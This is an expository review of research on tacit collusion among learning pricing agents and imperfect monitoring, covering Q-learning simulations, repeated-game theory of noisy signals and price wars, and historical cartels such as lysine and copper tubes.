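# Noise, Observability and Collusion Among Learning Agents

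## Tacit collusion, learning agents and what they can observe

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. In a cartel, by contrast, sellers talk to one another and agree on a price. Competition law mostly targets such communication, so tacit collusion is lawful in most places even when buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Economists long studied tacit collusion in human managers, who find it hard to achieve. Firms now use software for much of their pricing. This software learns from its own results, and in simulations it can reach high prices without being programmed to. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey this research in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* and note that no comprehensive theory yet predicts when learning agents will settle at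 competitive prices. Whether they do depends a good deal on what each agent can observe of its rivals and on how much chance affects its observations and earnings.

### Two sellers and a price cut

Suppose two shops sell similar goods and each picks a price every morning. If both charge a high price, both do well. Either could do even better for a day by undercutting the other, but if both cut their prices, both have thinner margins.

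Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market of this kind. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and buyers choose between the two products, or buy neither, according to a "logit" demand formula. Seller i sells

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1]

so a seller that raises its price p_i loses customers gradually and not all at once. The one-shot Nash price is the price at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, supposing that they meet only once. Here it is about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223 per period. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93, the joint-monopoly price, and earn 0.337 on each. But against a rival at 1.93, a seller earns most by dropping to about 1.66. Its profit then rises to 0.412 and the rival's falls to 0.201. In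 a single meeting nothing holds the high price in place.

Repetition changes the calculation, because tomorrow's prices can depend on today's. Suppose that a cut today sends both sellers back to the Nash price for good. The seller that cuts gains 0.075 once and loses 0.114 in every later period. How heavily the later losses weigh depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. The cut fails to pay if

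0.075 ≤ 0.114 × δ/(1 − δ)

which holds once δ reaches about 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues give for this market. A shop that reprices daily has a δ very close to 1, so impatience is unlikely to be what stops it. The folk theorem of game theory generalises the point: sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, many of them better for the players than the one-shot equilibrium. It establishes that such outcomes are possible and leaves open which of them a given pair of agents will reach, if any.

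Any price above the one-shot Nash level is supracompetitive, whatever sustains it. To measure how far agents get, researchers use the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash)

where π is the average profit per seller that the agents actually earn. Competitive profit gives 0 and joint-monopoly profit gives 1. In the logit market a Δ of 0.85 means about 0.32 per seller per period. Some studies compute the ratio from prices instead, and the two versions can differ a lot. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 have covered 67 percent of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices but about 86 percent of the distance in profit, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price.

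### Cooperation with and without a victim

The sellers face a social dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Two farmers who draw on one well have the same incentives. Each profits from pumping more, but heavy pumping by both lowers the water table, so both do better if both hold back. Anything that helps the farmers keep holding back, such as a meter on each pump that the other can read, should also help the sellers keep prices high.

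The two cases differ in their effect on outsiders. The farms' restraint need not harm anyone else, whereas the shops' restraint raises prices for their customers. In the logit market, a move from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by 0.23 per period and lowers consumer surplus, the standard money measure of what buyers gain from trade, by 0.39. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reserves the term "collusion" for payoffs above the Nash level that agents sustain at the expense of a third party. Research on cooperation among learning agents therefore bears on collusion too, although the conditions that favour cooperation are desirable to a designer who wants agents to share a resource and a concern for a competition authority.

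### Noise and monitoring

Chance can enter such a game at several points. Signal noise is random variation that makes an observation less informative about a rival's action. A cement supplier whose orders fall this month cannot tell whether a competitor gave a secret discount or builders had less work. Payoff noise is random variation in an agent's own reward, which makes its choices harder to evaluate. A café that raises its prices in a rainy week learns little about the effect of the increase from that week's takings. An action error is a move that differs from the one the agent's strategy called for. For example, an attendant might put too low a price on a petrol station's sign, and a rival across the road would see a price cut that nobody intended.

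One event can produce more than one kind of noise. A slump in building work makes it harder for the cement supplier to estimate how profitable its own price is (payoff noise) and to infer what its competitor charged (signal noise). If the supplier could read the competitor's invoices, the slump would cause only payoff noise.

Monitoring is what an agent learns about its rivals' past actions. Economists distinguish three forms, which Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compare in the laboratory in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Under perfect monitoring, each agent sees exactly what the others did, as two petrol stations do when each can read the other's sign. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same noisy signal. Egg producers who sell through one wholesale market all see the same price, but a low price may mean that somebody shipped too many eggs or that demand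 was weak. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own noisy signal. The cement suppliers each know only their own orders, so they may disagree about whether anybody cheated. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists collusion under secret price-cutting as an application of private monitoring, and attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

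### How a Q-learning agent sets a price

The typical learning agent in these experiments starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rival. Most studies use Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of each action a in each state s. For a pricing agent the action is a price. The state is whatever the agent observes and remembers, for example both sellers' prices in the previous period. After each period the agent revises one estimate:

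Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) Q_old(s, a) + α [π + δ max_a′ Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the state that follows. The max term is the highest estimate among all actions a′ available in s′, so the bracket adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of continuing well from s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on new experience. With α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, an old estimate of 6.0, a profit of 0.32 and a best estimate of 6.4 in the next state, the bracket is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.4, and the estimate moves from 6.0 to 6.06. All other estimates stay the same, because plain Q-learning learns nothing from a period about the prices it did not charge. An agent with counterfactual feedback, meaning information about what other prices would have earned, could revise many estimates at once.

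An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it also needs to explore, which means choosing actions that do not look best to learn about them. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, the agent draws a price at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let ε decline as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β is 0.000004 in their main setting. Their agents still explored about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and less than 2 percent of the time after a million.

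Noise enters the Q-learning update in several ways. Payoff noise enters through π, and signal noise enters through s and s′ whenever the state contains a noisy reading of the rival's price. An action error puts a price into the rival's state that no strategy called for. Exploration does the same deliberately, since a rival cannot tell an exploratory price cut from a calculated one. Q-learning provably finds the best policy, under suitable conditions, for a single agent in an environment that does not change. Even without noise, this guarantee no longer holds when the environment contains another learner, because the profit that follows a given price shifts as the other agent learns.

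### The 2020 baseline

Calvano and colleagues put two such agents into the logit market with δ = 0.95, and their result became the field's reference point. Each agent chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and saw both prices from the previous period exactly. Each agent therefore had 225 states and 3,375 estimates. The researchers defended the assumption of perfect monitoring by pointing to Amazon, where sellers can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. They ran 1,000 sessions per setting and stopped a session when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

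The agents reached a profit gain of about 85 percent in the main setting, and 70 to 90 percent across the learning and exploration rates tested. The gain fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the authors took trained pairs and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The initial cut cost the agent that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and one-period cuts to the price that maximized immediate profit were unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The authors attribute the temporary nature of the punishment to exploration, because an exploring agent eventually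 cuts its price by chance, and a pair that punished forever would stay trapped at low prices. Two controls also suggest that punishment kept prices up. When the authors lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and agents without memory, which cannot punish, priced nearly competitively.

They also added random demand shocks that the agents could not see before setting prices. The profit gain fell to 80 percent with moderate shocks and to 70 percent with larger ones. The agents still saw each other's prices exactly, so the shocks only added noise to payoffs, and the decline doesn't show what happens when a price cut is hard to detect.

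Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment has practical limits. Sessions took from about 400,000 to several million periods to settle, which would be years even if a period lasted only minutes. When they paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain at first dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel regard the slowness as decisive. They add that the competitors must all adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same moment, and that such coordination itself suggests a cartel agreement. The objection about speed has since weakened. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer type of learner in the same kind of market and found that it could reach collusive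 prices within 50,000 periods.

### Collusion and merely high prices

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. A high price therefore does not prove collusion. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without any firm needing to fear its rivals' reaction.

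Learning agents can fail to meet this definition in several ways. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, distinguish at least three phenomena called algorithmic collusion. The first is the reward-and-punishment pattern. In the second, sellers estimate demand as if they had no competitors and so misjudge how many customers they would lose by raising prices. In the third, agents without memory drift into high prices together because of the way they learn.

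Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion when punishment sustains them and "spurious" when the agents fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. They produced both in one simulated market. Agents that explored at random, remembered the previous period's prices and had a high discount factor earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts. Without memory, agents that explored at random almost always settled one step above cost. But memoryless agents settled well above cost when they started with inflated estimates of every price's value and explored only as experience brought those estimates down, even though they could not punish price cuts.

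The two mechanisms respond differently to a change in what agents can see. If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, hiding sellers' prices from one another should weaken that threat, because sellers cannot punish a price cut they do not detect. If prices are high because the agents have not discovered that a cut is profitable, hiding rivals' prices does not address the cause, and giving agents better information about their own alternatives is more likely to lower prices.

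Results are harder to classify than the definitions suggest, and even the 2020 baseline is in dispute. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and then froze their strategies. Prices were again high, and they fell and then recovered after a forced cut. A one-period cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But the paper also computed the most profitable deviation against each frozen rival, allowing it to last many periods and anticipate the rival's reactions. This deviation raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. A forced price increase set off the same drop and return as a cut. In 89 percent of pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or cycle, so the return would have followed any disturbance. The paper attributes the persistence of high prices to exploration fading before either agent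 tries the profitable deviation.

Even so, the retaliation still deters the simplest kind of cut, and a rule that punishes increases as well as cuts can belong to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had also noted that after a small forced cut, both agents went below the forced price before recovering, which would look odd if they were simply returning to their resting point. Training matters too. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation shrank to 10.4 percent but did not disappear, though five pairs is a small sample. Frick finds mixed results even among the newer learners. Learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations, and where punishment did not support the high prices, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

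## Detecting a price cut through a noisy signal

The agents that Calvano and colleagues simulated saw every price cut. A seller like the cement supplier, whose rivals negotiate prices privately with each customer, can only guess at a discount from its own lost orders. Since the 1960s, economists have worked out how much collusion can survive this noise.

### Stigler and the secret discount

The economist George Stigler set out the problem in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He assumed that sellers want to raise prices together and asked what prevents them. A seller that secretly undercuts an agreed price can earn more than one that keeps to it, so the agreement lasts only if rivals can detect cuts. Once they detect a cut, they match it or the seller withdraws it, and the advantage disappears. Stigler concluded that policing an agreement is a problem in the theory of information.

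How quickly rivals discover a price cut depends on the buyers. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about each discount. If a seller gives the discount to 100 customers, the rival hears of at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. With 1,000 customers, the probability is above 99.99 percent. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold against many small buyers even where a few large ones get discounts. He expected it to work especially well against governments, which reveal every price by opening sealed bids in public, and poorly in construction, where the important buyers keep changing.

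If nobody reports a discount, a seller has to infer it from how customers move between sellers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when 15 losses are expected is weak evidence, because the difference is only about 1.5 standard deviations. Losing 400 of 1,000 when 300 are expected is a difference of almost 7 standard deviations, which is strong enough evidence that the player should quit the game.

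Stigler's own model works the same way. Most customers return to their usual supplier and a few drift away at random. A seller becomes suspicious when the number of customers it loses and the number of those who go to one rival are both more than one standard deviation above average. Chance alone produces that combination about 10 percent of the time. Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take without crossing these thresholds. With two sellers and a 90 percent chance that a customer returns, the cheater could add 4.2 percent to its sales if there were 100 buyers, but only 2.1 percent if there were 400, because random movements average out in larger numbers. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, it could take 5.4 percent from each rival, or about 50 percent altogether. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the limit would fall to about 29 percent.

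Sellers who detect cuts slowly or incompletely can still collude a little. Stigler expected them to keep prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that a secret cut gains little, or to collude only where they can police the agreement. He is less specific about how sellers respond when they suspect a cut. Matching a rival's cut is a mild response, and a test with a 10 percent error rate will regularly flag innocent sellers.

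### How patience makes up for poor detection

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of imperfect detection for two sellers who would punish a price cut by returning to the competitive price forever. If one seller cuts its price, the other detects the cut with probability ρ, in which case both see a bad signal. Without a cut, the signal is always good, so there are no false alarms.

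Let π_C be a seller's profit per period under collusion, π_N its profit at the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and π_D its profit in the period when it cheats. As in the logit market, a cut brings a single gain and then a loss in every later period, but the loss now follows only with probability ρ. The cut fails to pay if

π_D − π_C ≤ ρ × δ(π_C − π_N)/(1 − δ)

Solving for the discount factor gives the patience threshold:

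δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / [π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)]

A cheater that escapes detection faces the same choice again in the next period, so if a single price cut is unprofitable, a series of cuts is too.

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) uses a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price is, on average, 300 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. In the one-shot equilibrium each firm produces 100 units, the price is 100, and each earns 10,000. If they split the monopoly output, each produces 75, the price is 150, and each earns 11,250. Against a rival producing 75, a firm does best for one period by producing 112.5, which lowers the price to 112.5 and earns it 12,656. Cheating gains the firm 1,406 once, but it risks losing 1,250 in every later period if both firms return to the one-shot equilibrium.

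If detection is certain, collusion requires a δ of at least about 0.53. The threshold rises to 0.69 when a cut has a 50% chance of going unnoticed and to 0.92 when the rival notices only one cut in ten. Firms that interact weekly would easily meet even the highest threshold. As long as false alarms cannot occur, enough patience can make up for almost any weakness in detection.

Each seller's threshold depends on its rival's information, not its own. If firm A notices every cut and firm B notices one in ten, B needs a δ of at least 0.53 and A needs at least 0.92. With a common δ of 0.8, A would cheat and the arrangement would fail. Keppo and colleagues later used language-model agents to test this prediction about unequal data.

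### The cost of false alarms

The patience threshold changes once innocent sellers can produce bad signals. Let p now stand for the probability of a bad signal when both firms cooperate, and q for its probability after a cut. If a bad signal ends collusion for ever, collusion is worth

W = (π_C − π_N) / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

more than permanent competition, because it survives each period only with probability 1 − p. Cheating raises the chance of losing W from p to q, so collusion holds if

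π_D − π_C ≤ δ(q − p)(π_C − π_N) / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

False alarms make this condition harder to meet in two ways. They shrink q − p, because a cheater has less to fear from a punishment that may come anyway. They also shrink W, because a firm has less to lose from the end of an arrangement that will soon end by chance.

In the Cournot market with δ = 0.95, q = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of p = 0.1, the expected loss from cheating is about 4,095, compared with a gain of 1,406. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium, but the first false alarm ends it permanently. That happens after ten periods on average, so the firms keep only about 35 percent of the extra profit they would earn from uninterrupted collusion. At p = 0.3 the expected loss drops to about 1,063, which is less than the gain, so cheating is profitable.

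At p = 0.1, permanent punishment is needlessly severe because the threatened loss is almost three times what deterrence requires. Suppose instead that the firms compete for a few periods after a bad signal and then return to the monopoly output. Three periods are slightly too few to deter the cut, but four are enough, and the firms then keep about 74 percent of the gain. At p = 0.3, temporary punishment does not help because even permanent punishment is too weak.

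The firms can also make cheating less tempting by restricting output less. If each produces 80 units instead of 75, profit per firm falls only from 11,250 to 11,200, but the gain from the best one-period cheat falls from 1,406 to 900. With equally informative signals, a two-period punishment would then be enough to deter cheating, and the firms would keep about 81 percent of the original gain from colluding. This illustrates Stigler's point about moderate prices. Noise reduces the profit firms can sustain, both by lowering the collusive price and by making them spend time punishing.

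### Price wars although nobody cheats

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, present an equilibrium model in which several firms sell an identical product and choose their outputs in each period. The price depends on total output and on a random demand shock that no firm observes. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, so monitoring is public and noisy.

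The firms follow a trigger strategy. They restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger price. If the price falls below it, a price war begins, in which they all produce the Cournot output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price meanwhile. Then they restrict output again. In equilibrium, the profit from producing slightly more must equal the expected loss from making a price war slightly more likely. This condition is stricter than the one in the Cournot example, which considered a single large cut, because a firm might otherwise raise its output by an amount too small to stand out. Under the most profitable trigger strategy, the firms generally produce more than the monopoly output even between price wars, accepting a lower profit then in return for fewer or shorter wars.

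Because the strategy makes compliance each firm's best choice, no firm ever cheats. The firms know this, so when the price collapses, they know weak demand is the cause. They start the price war anyway, because if firms ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk and would do so. No firm wants to opt out of the war while it lasts, since the Cournot output is its best reply to rivals who produce theirs.

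Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm in each normal week, and price wars that last ten weeks. A war then breaks out about once a year, and the firms collude about 80 percent of the time. These values are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

In Green and Porter's model, sudden price drops and later recoveries recur indefinitely because the firms are colluding successfully. The model changed how economists interpreted price wars. Observers had often taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had collapsed, and some had argued that such industries needed no intervention.

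Green and Porter acknowledge that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. The industry is stable, and firms know each other's costs and the distribution of demand shocks. They compete only through output, so they cannot single out one suspect for punishment. They must all see the same price, or they would not know whether a price war had begun.

### Getting the most from a bad signal

Firms could use a better punishment than the simple one Green and Porter chose. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) finds the most profitable equilibrium in the same model among those in which all firms always behave alike. This equilibrium needs only two output levels and two sets of prices, one that ends collusion and one that ends the price war. During a war, firms produce more than the Cournot output because a very low price makes a return to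 collusion more likely.

Firms get more deterrence for each false alarm by reserving a severe punishment for the most incriminating prices than by answering mildly suspicious prices with mild punishments. The blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that a wider range of punishable prices separates good from bad behaviour less well. Suppose the random part of the price in the Cournot market follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 37.5. A price below 112.5 is then about three times as likely after the large cut as after cooperation, while a price below 75 is about seven times as likely.

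In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) extended the analysis to a broad class of games, including games between unequal players. They studied equilibria in which players do not randomise. Their central tool, "self-generation", relies on the fact that players can reward and punish each other through future payoffs. A set of payoffs is self-generating if each one can arise from some choice of actions today followed by promised payoffs from the same set, with promises that make today's actions worthwhile. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. This turns a problem with an infinite horizon into a series of one-period problems, which a computer can solve step by step. The paper also proves that efficient play can rely on promises from the extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs,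 and that greater patience never shrinks the set of average equilibrium payoffs.

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) uses the same kind of equilibrium to study the effect of a better signal. Following the statistician David Blackwell, it calls one signal more informative than another if adding random noise to the first reproduces the second. When the signal improves in this sense, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands. In a market where all firms see only the price, less random demand therefore lets them sustain every payoff they could sustain before, and possibly more. The theorem covers only better evidence about past actions, and some other kinds of information can hurt a cartel. Because the theorem concerns the whole set of equilibria, the best outcome for the firms can improve while the competitive outcome remains an equilibrium.

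### Why reacting quickly can destroy collusion

Under perfect monitoring, firms that can change their prices more often find it easier to collude, because a cheater profits for less time before being punished. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this intuition fails when monitoring is noisy. They separated three changes that people tend to lump together as "more frequent interaction": a lower interest rate, a shorter time for which players must keep to an action, and a shorter delay before accumulated information reaches them. The three are equivalent under perfect monitoring. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but if the rate is already low, shortening the action period or the information delay always hurts it.

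A longer delay helps because it combines many weak pieces of evidence into one stronger piece. Partners who review a month of results at once can reserve punishment for an exceptionally bad month. If they see results every day, they must either judge on a single day's evidence or wait, and while they wait they can adjust their behavior to the results so far. After a good first week, for instance, a partner can slacken for the rest of the month because the final total is likely to look acceptable.

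Cooperation also depends on the kind of news players receive. In the 1991 model, news arrives at random moments, rarely more than once in a short period. If cheating makes bad news more frequent, players can punish when it arrives, and some cooperation survives. If cooperation makes good news more frequent, players would have to punish when no news arrives. Almost every short period passes without news, so they would be punishing almost constantly, which makes cooperation impossible.

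Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms in a market like Green and Porter's. The firms sell identical goods, the price depends only on their total output, and noise affects the price continuously, without sudden events. As the time between output decisions shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the one-shot Nash level.

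The result comes from false alarms, in which noise alone sets off a price war. If h is the time between decisions, the noise in the average price over one period has variance σ²/h, so a given amount of overproduction shifts that price by a number of standard deviations proportional to √h. The gain from overproducing for one period is proportional to h, so deterrence requires overproduction to raise the chance of a price war by an amount also proportional to h. That increase is roughly the shift multiplied by the height of the bell curve at the trigger price, so the height must be proportional to √h. As h shrinks, the probability of a false alarm, which is the area under the curve below the trigger price, therefore falls at nearly the same rate as √h.

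A period one hundredth as long therefore has a false-alarm probability about one tenth as large. But a day contains a hundred times as many periods, so it has about ten times as many false alarms. As the period length h approaches zero, false alarms eliminate the entire gain from collusion, even if a price war could push profits to zero. Shorter periods also reduce the temptation to cheat, which helps the firms at first, so collusion is most profitable at some intermediate period length. If h stays fixed and the firms become very patient instead, they can come close to monopoly profit.

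In one of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's simulated markets, an observer could tell at a glance from the price whether the firms were colluding. Collusion still could not last, because each decision to punish rests on the latest small movement of the price. Payments between the firms cannot replace price wars either. A low price shows that some firm overproduced, but not which one. If a low price entitled one firm to compensation, that firm would have a reason to overproduce to cause it.

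The makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into this difficulty in the 1990s. They first tried to police a target price, but when prices fell they could not tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's monthly sales figures, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this removed two of the conditions for their result, because the evidence now came in monthly batches and identified individual firms.

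The theorem applies to software that adjusts output every few seconds in response to a noisy market price. Such software would face far more false alarms than a manager who checks the market once a month if both achieved the same deterrence, so its speed would not make it better at enforcing restraint. Speed mostly helps collusion among online sellers who can read each other's prices, but the theorem does not cover them.

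### When each seller sees a different signal

Green and Porter's firms share one price signal, whereas Stigler's sellers, who watch their own customers, have private monitoring.

Suppose that two sellers cooperate and each independently has a 10 percent chance of a bad month. Each plans to punish the other after a bad month of its own. Seller A has a bad month. In equilibrium B has not cheated, so A should attribute the result to bad luck. A also knows that B probably had a normal month and intends to keep its price high. If A starts a punishment, it undercuts a rival that is still cooperating, as a cheater would, and B may respond in kind. The threat of punishment was supposed to make such a cut unprofitable, so A prefers not to punish. But if A never punishes, B can cheat safely.

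The problem does not arise when the signal is public. A knows that B has seen the same bad price and is about to compete, so A's best reply is to compete too. The formula for ρ assumes this kind of signal, since detection by one seller produces a signal that both see. The thresholds of 0.69 and 0.92 are therefore too optimistic for sellers who do not share their suspicions.

In theory, firms can still sustain cooperation. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, studies a Cournot duopoly in which each firm sees its own noisy price. If the noise can move that price only within a fairly narrow range, the firms can sustain the full cartel output with a modified version of permanent punishment. Sugaya (2012) proves a more general folk theorem for private monitoring. If each player can receive enough different signals and is sufficiently patient, almost any payoff that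 a folk theorem allows under perfect monitoring can also be an equilibrium payoff under private monitoring.

Players may also do better if their strategies depend on their own past actions as well as on public signals. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows that these "private strategies" sometimes make better use of the same information. For example, a firm that has just produced little can draw a different conclusion from a low price than a firm that has just produced a lot. Most earlier results, including those on optimal price wars, cover only strategies based on public signals. Sannikov and Skrzypacz checked one important class of private strategies and found that it did not make collusion work in their market.

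Sellers have a simpler remedy if they can talk. Suppose two firms report their sales to each other every month. When both charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together with demand. If one secretly cuts its price, its sales rise while the other's fall, so comparing the two reports reveals a cut that neither report would reveal alone. Both firms see the same reports, so they can also agree that a punishment is due. Awaya and Krishna's *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) belongs to this line of research.

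*Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) shows that collusion also depends on how firms respond to sales reports. In its model, prices are secret but each firm's sales are public, as they were in the lysine and vitamin cartels. A price war that punishes everybody after unequal sales cannot sustain any collusion. For example, with two firms and a fixed number of customers, a small price cut makes it more likely that the cheater ends up with too many customers and less likely that it ends up with too few. These changes cancel, so the chance of a war stays about the same. Collusion works if a firm that exceeds its quota compensates one that falls short, because cutting its price then always raises the amount a firm expects to pay. In practice, cartel members made such payments by buying from each other.

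False reports remain a danger, since a firm that owes compensation has a reason to understate its sales. Regular reports and payments also leave evidence of a cartel. Firms with private signals thus have the most to gain from the contacts that competition law targets. Learning agents without a channel for such contacts could not use this remedy.

### What sellers can sustain and what learners will reach

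Like the folk theorem, these results do not determine which equilibrium firms will reach, and competing in every period is always one of them. Green and Porter thought a tacit version of their scheme was logically possible but found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the firms must coordinate on the restricted output, the trigger price and the length of the price war.

The firms in these models also know how often bad signals follow good behaviour, and they punish a rival they believe is innocent because they understand that firms would otherwise cheat. A Q-learning agent would have to learn from its own profits to raise output after a low price and restrain it at other times. Calzolari and colleagues found that Q-learners placed in Green and Porter's market can nonetheless develop temporary price wars.

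Learning also adds kinds of noise that the theory leaves out. Green and Porter's firms know the distribution of demand and care only about expected profit, so demand shocks harm them only as signal noise. Those shocks also harm a learner as payoff noise, and its rival's exploration adds moves that resemble action errors.

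## When better information makes collusion harder

Under Kandori's theorem, a more precise public signal never hurts a cartel, because firms that share a signal can always agree to act on a noisier version of it. They cannot do this with private information, since nobody can make a firm ignore what it alone knows. Information about demand can hurt a cartel even when every firm has it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, retell an old example in which two sellers must each fill a cart with ice cream or umbrellas. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and split a smaller profit.

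Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of giving a cartel's members more information. Firms detect cheating more easily (the monitoring effect), and they can fit the collusive price to market conditions (the coordination effect). Only the third, the deviation effect, works against the cartel, because a firm that wants to cheat can fit its cheating to those conditions too.

### Seeing into a rival's market

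Their main result concerns cartels that divide territory, with each firm selling only in its home market, where its costs are lowest. In one of their examples there are ten markets, and demand in each at price p is 4 − p units in a good period and 3 − p in a bad one. A unit costs nothing to supply at home and 1 to supply abroad. The markets are paired so that one is good when the other is bad, so firms cannot tell from industry sales which markets are doing well.

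Suppose that conditions carry over to the next period with probability 0.9. A home firm then charges 1.95 after a good period and 1.55 after a bad one, and an intruder has to undercut that price to take the market. An intruder that doesn't know which price to expect does best by charging just under 1.55, which wins the market in either case and earns about 1.07 on average. If it has seen the home firm's recent prices and sales, it can charge almost 1.95 in markets that had a good period and almost 1.55 in those that had a bad one, and it earns about 1.35 on average. The best time to invade is after a bad period in the intruder's own market, when it has the least future profit to lose. Firms that see only industry sales need a discount factor of about 0.79 to stay out of each other's markets, and firms that see everything need about 0.82. The difference is small here, but it is the opposite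 of what Stigler predicted.

The theorem holds only under conditions that remove the other two effects. A firm must always notice when a rival enters its home market, and must be able to set its own price without information from other markets. Firms must also know each other's costs, so that they can punish an intruder as harshly as possible, and a signal about one price must carry no direct information about other prices or demand. Under these conditions, better information about rivals never lowers the patience firms need to keep the markets divided, and can raise it.

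The monitoring effect returns if entry can go unnoticed. In a two-firm example, Sugaya and Wolitzky use one measure of precision for both the chance of detecting an intruder and each firm's knowledge of demand abroad. Collusion is easiest at an intermediate precision, and it requires as much patience with no precision as with full precision. The precision at which collusion is easiest falls as demand becomes more persistent, because last period's sales then reveal more about current demand.

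Several European cartels acted as if they knew that better information could make collusion harder. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator and secretly entered their own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. The copper plumbing tube cartel first compiled each producer's figures and later switched to aggregate statistics from an outside bureau. It divided national markets, and national certification labels on the tubes made foreign sales easy to spot. Firms may also report more honestly when rivals will not see their figures, which would also explain why these cartels shared only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the correlation across cartels as weak and not statistically significant.

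*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that hid current bids rather than past ones. When the ring worried about defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A defector then had to guess how low to bid and might lose the auction anyway.

### Price wars in good times

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars During Booms* (1986) that sellers who can see a boom have trouble colluding during it. A price cut wins more business than usual in a boom, while the punishment comes later, when demand is no better than average.

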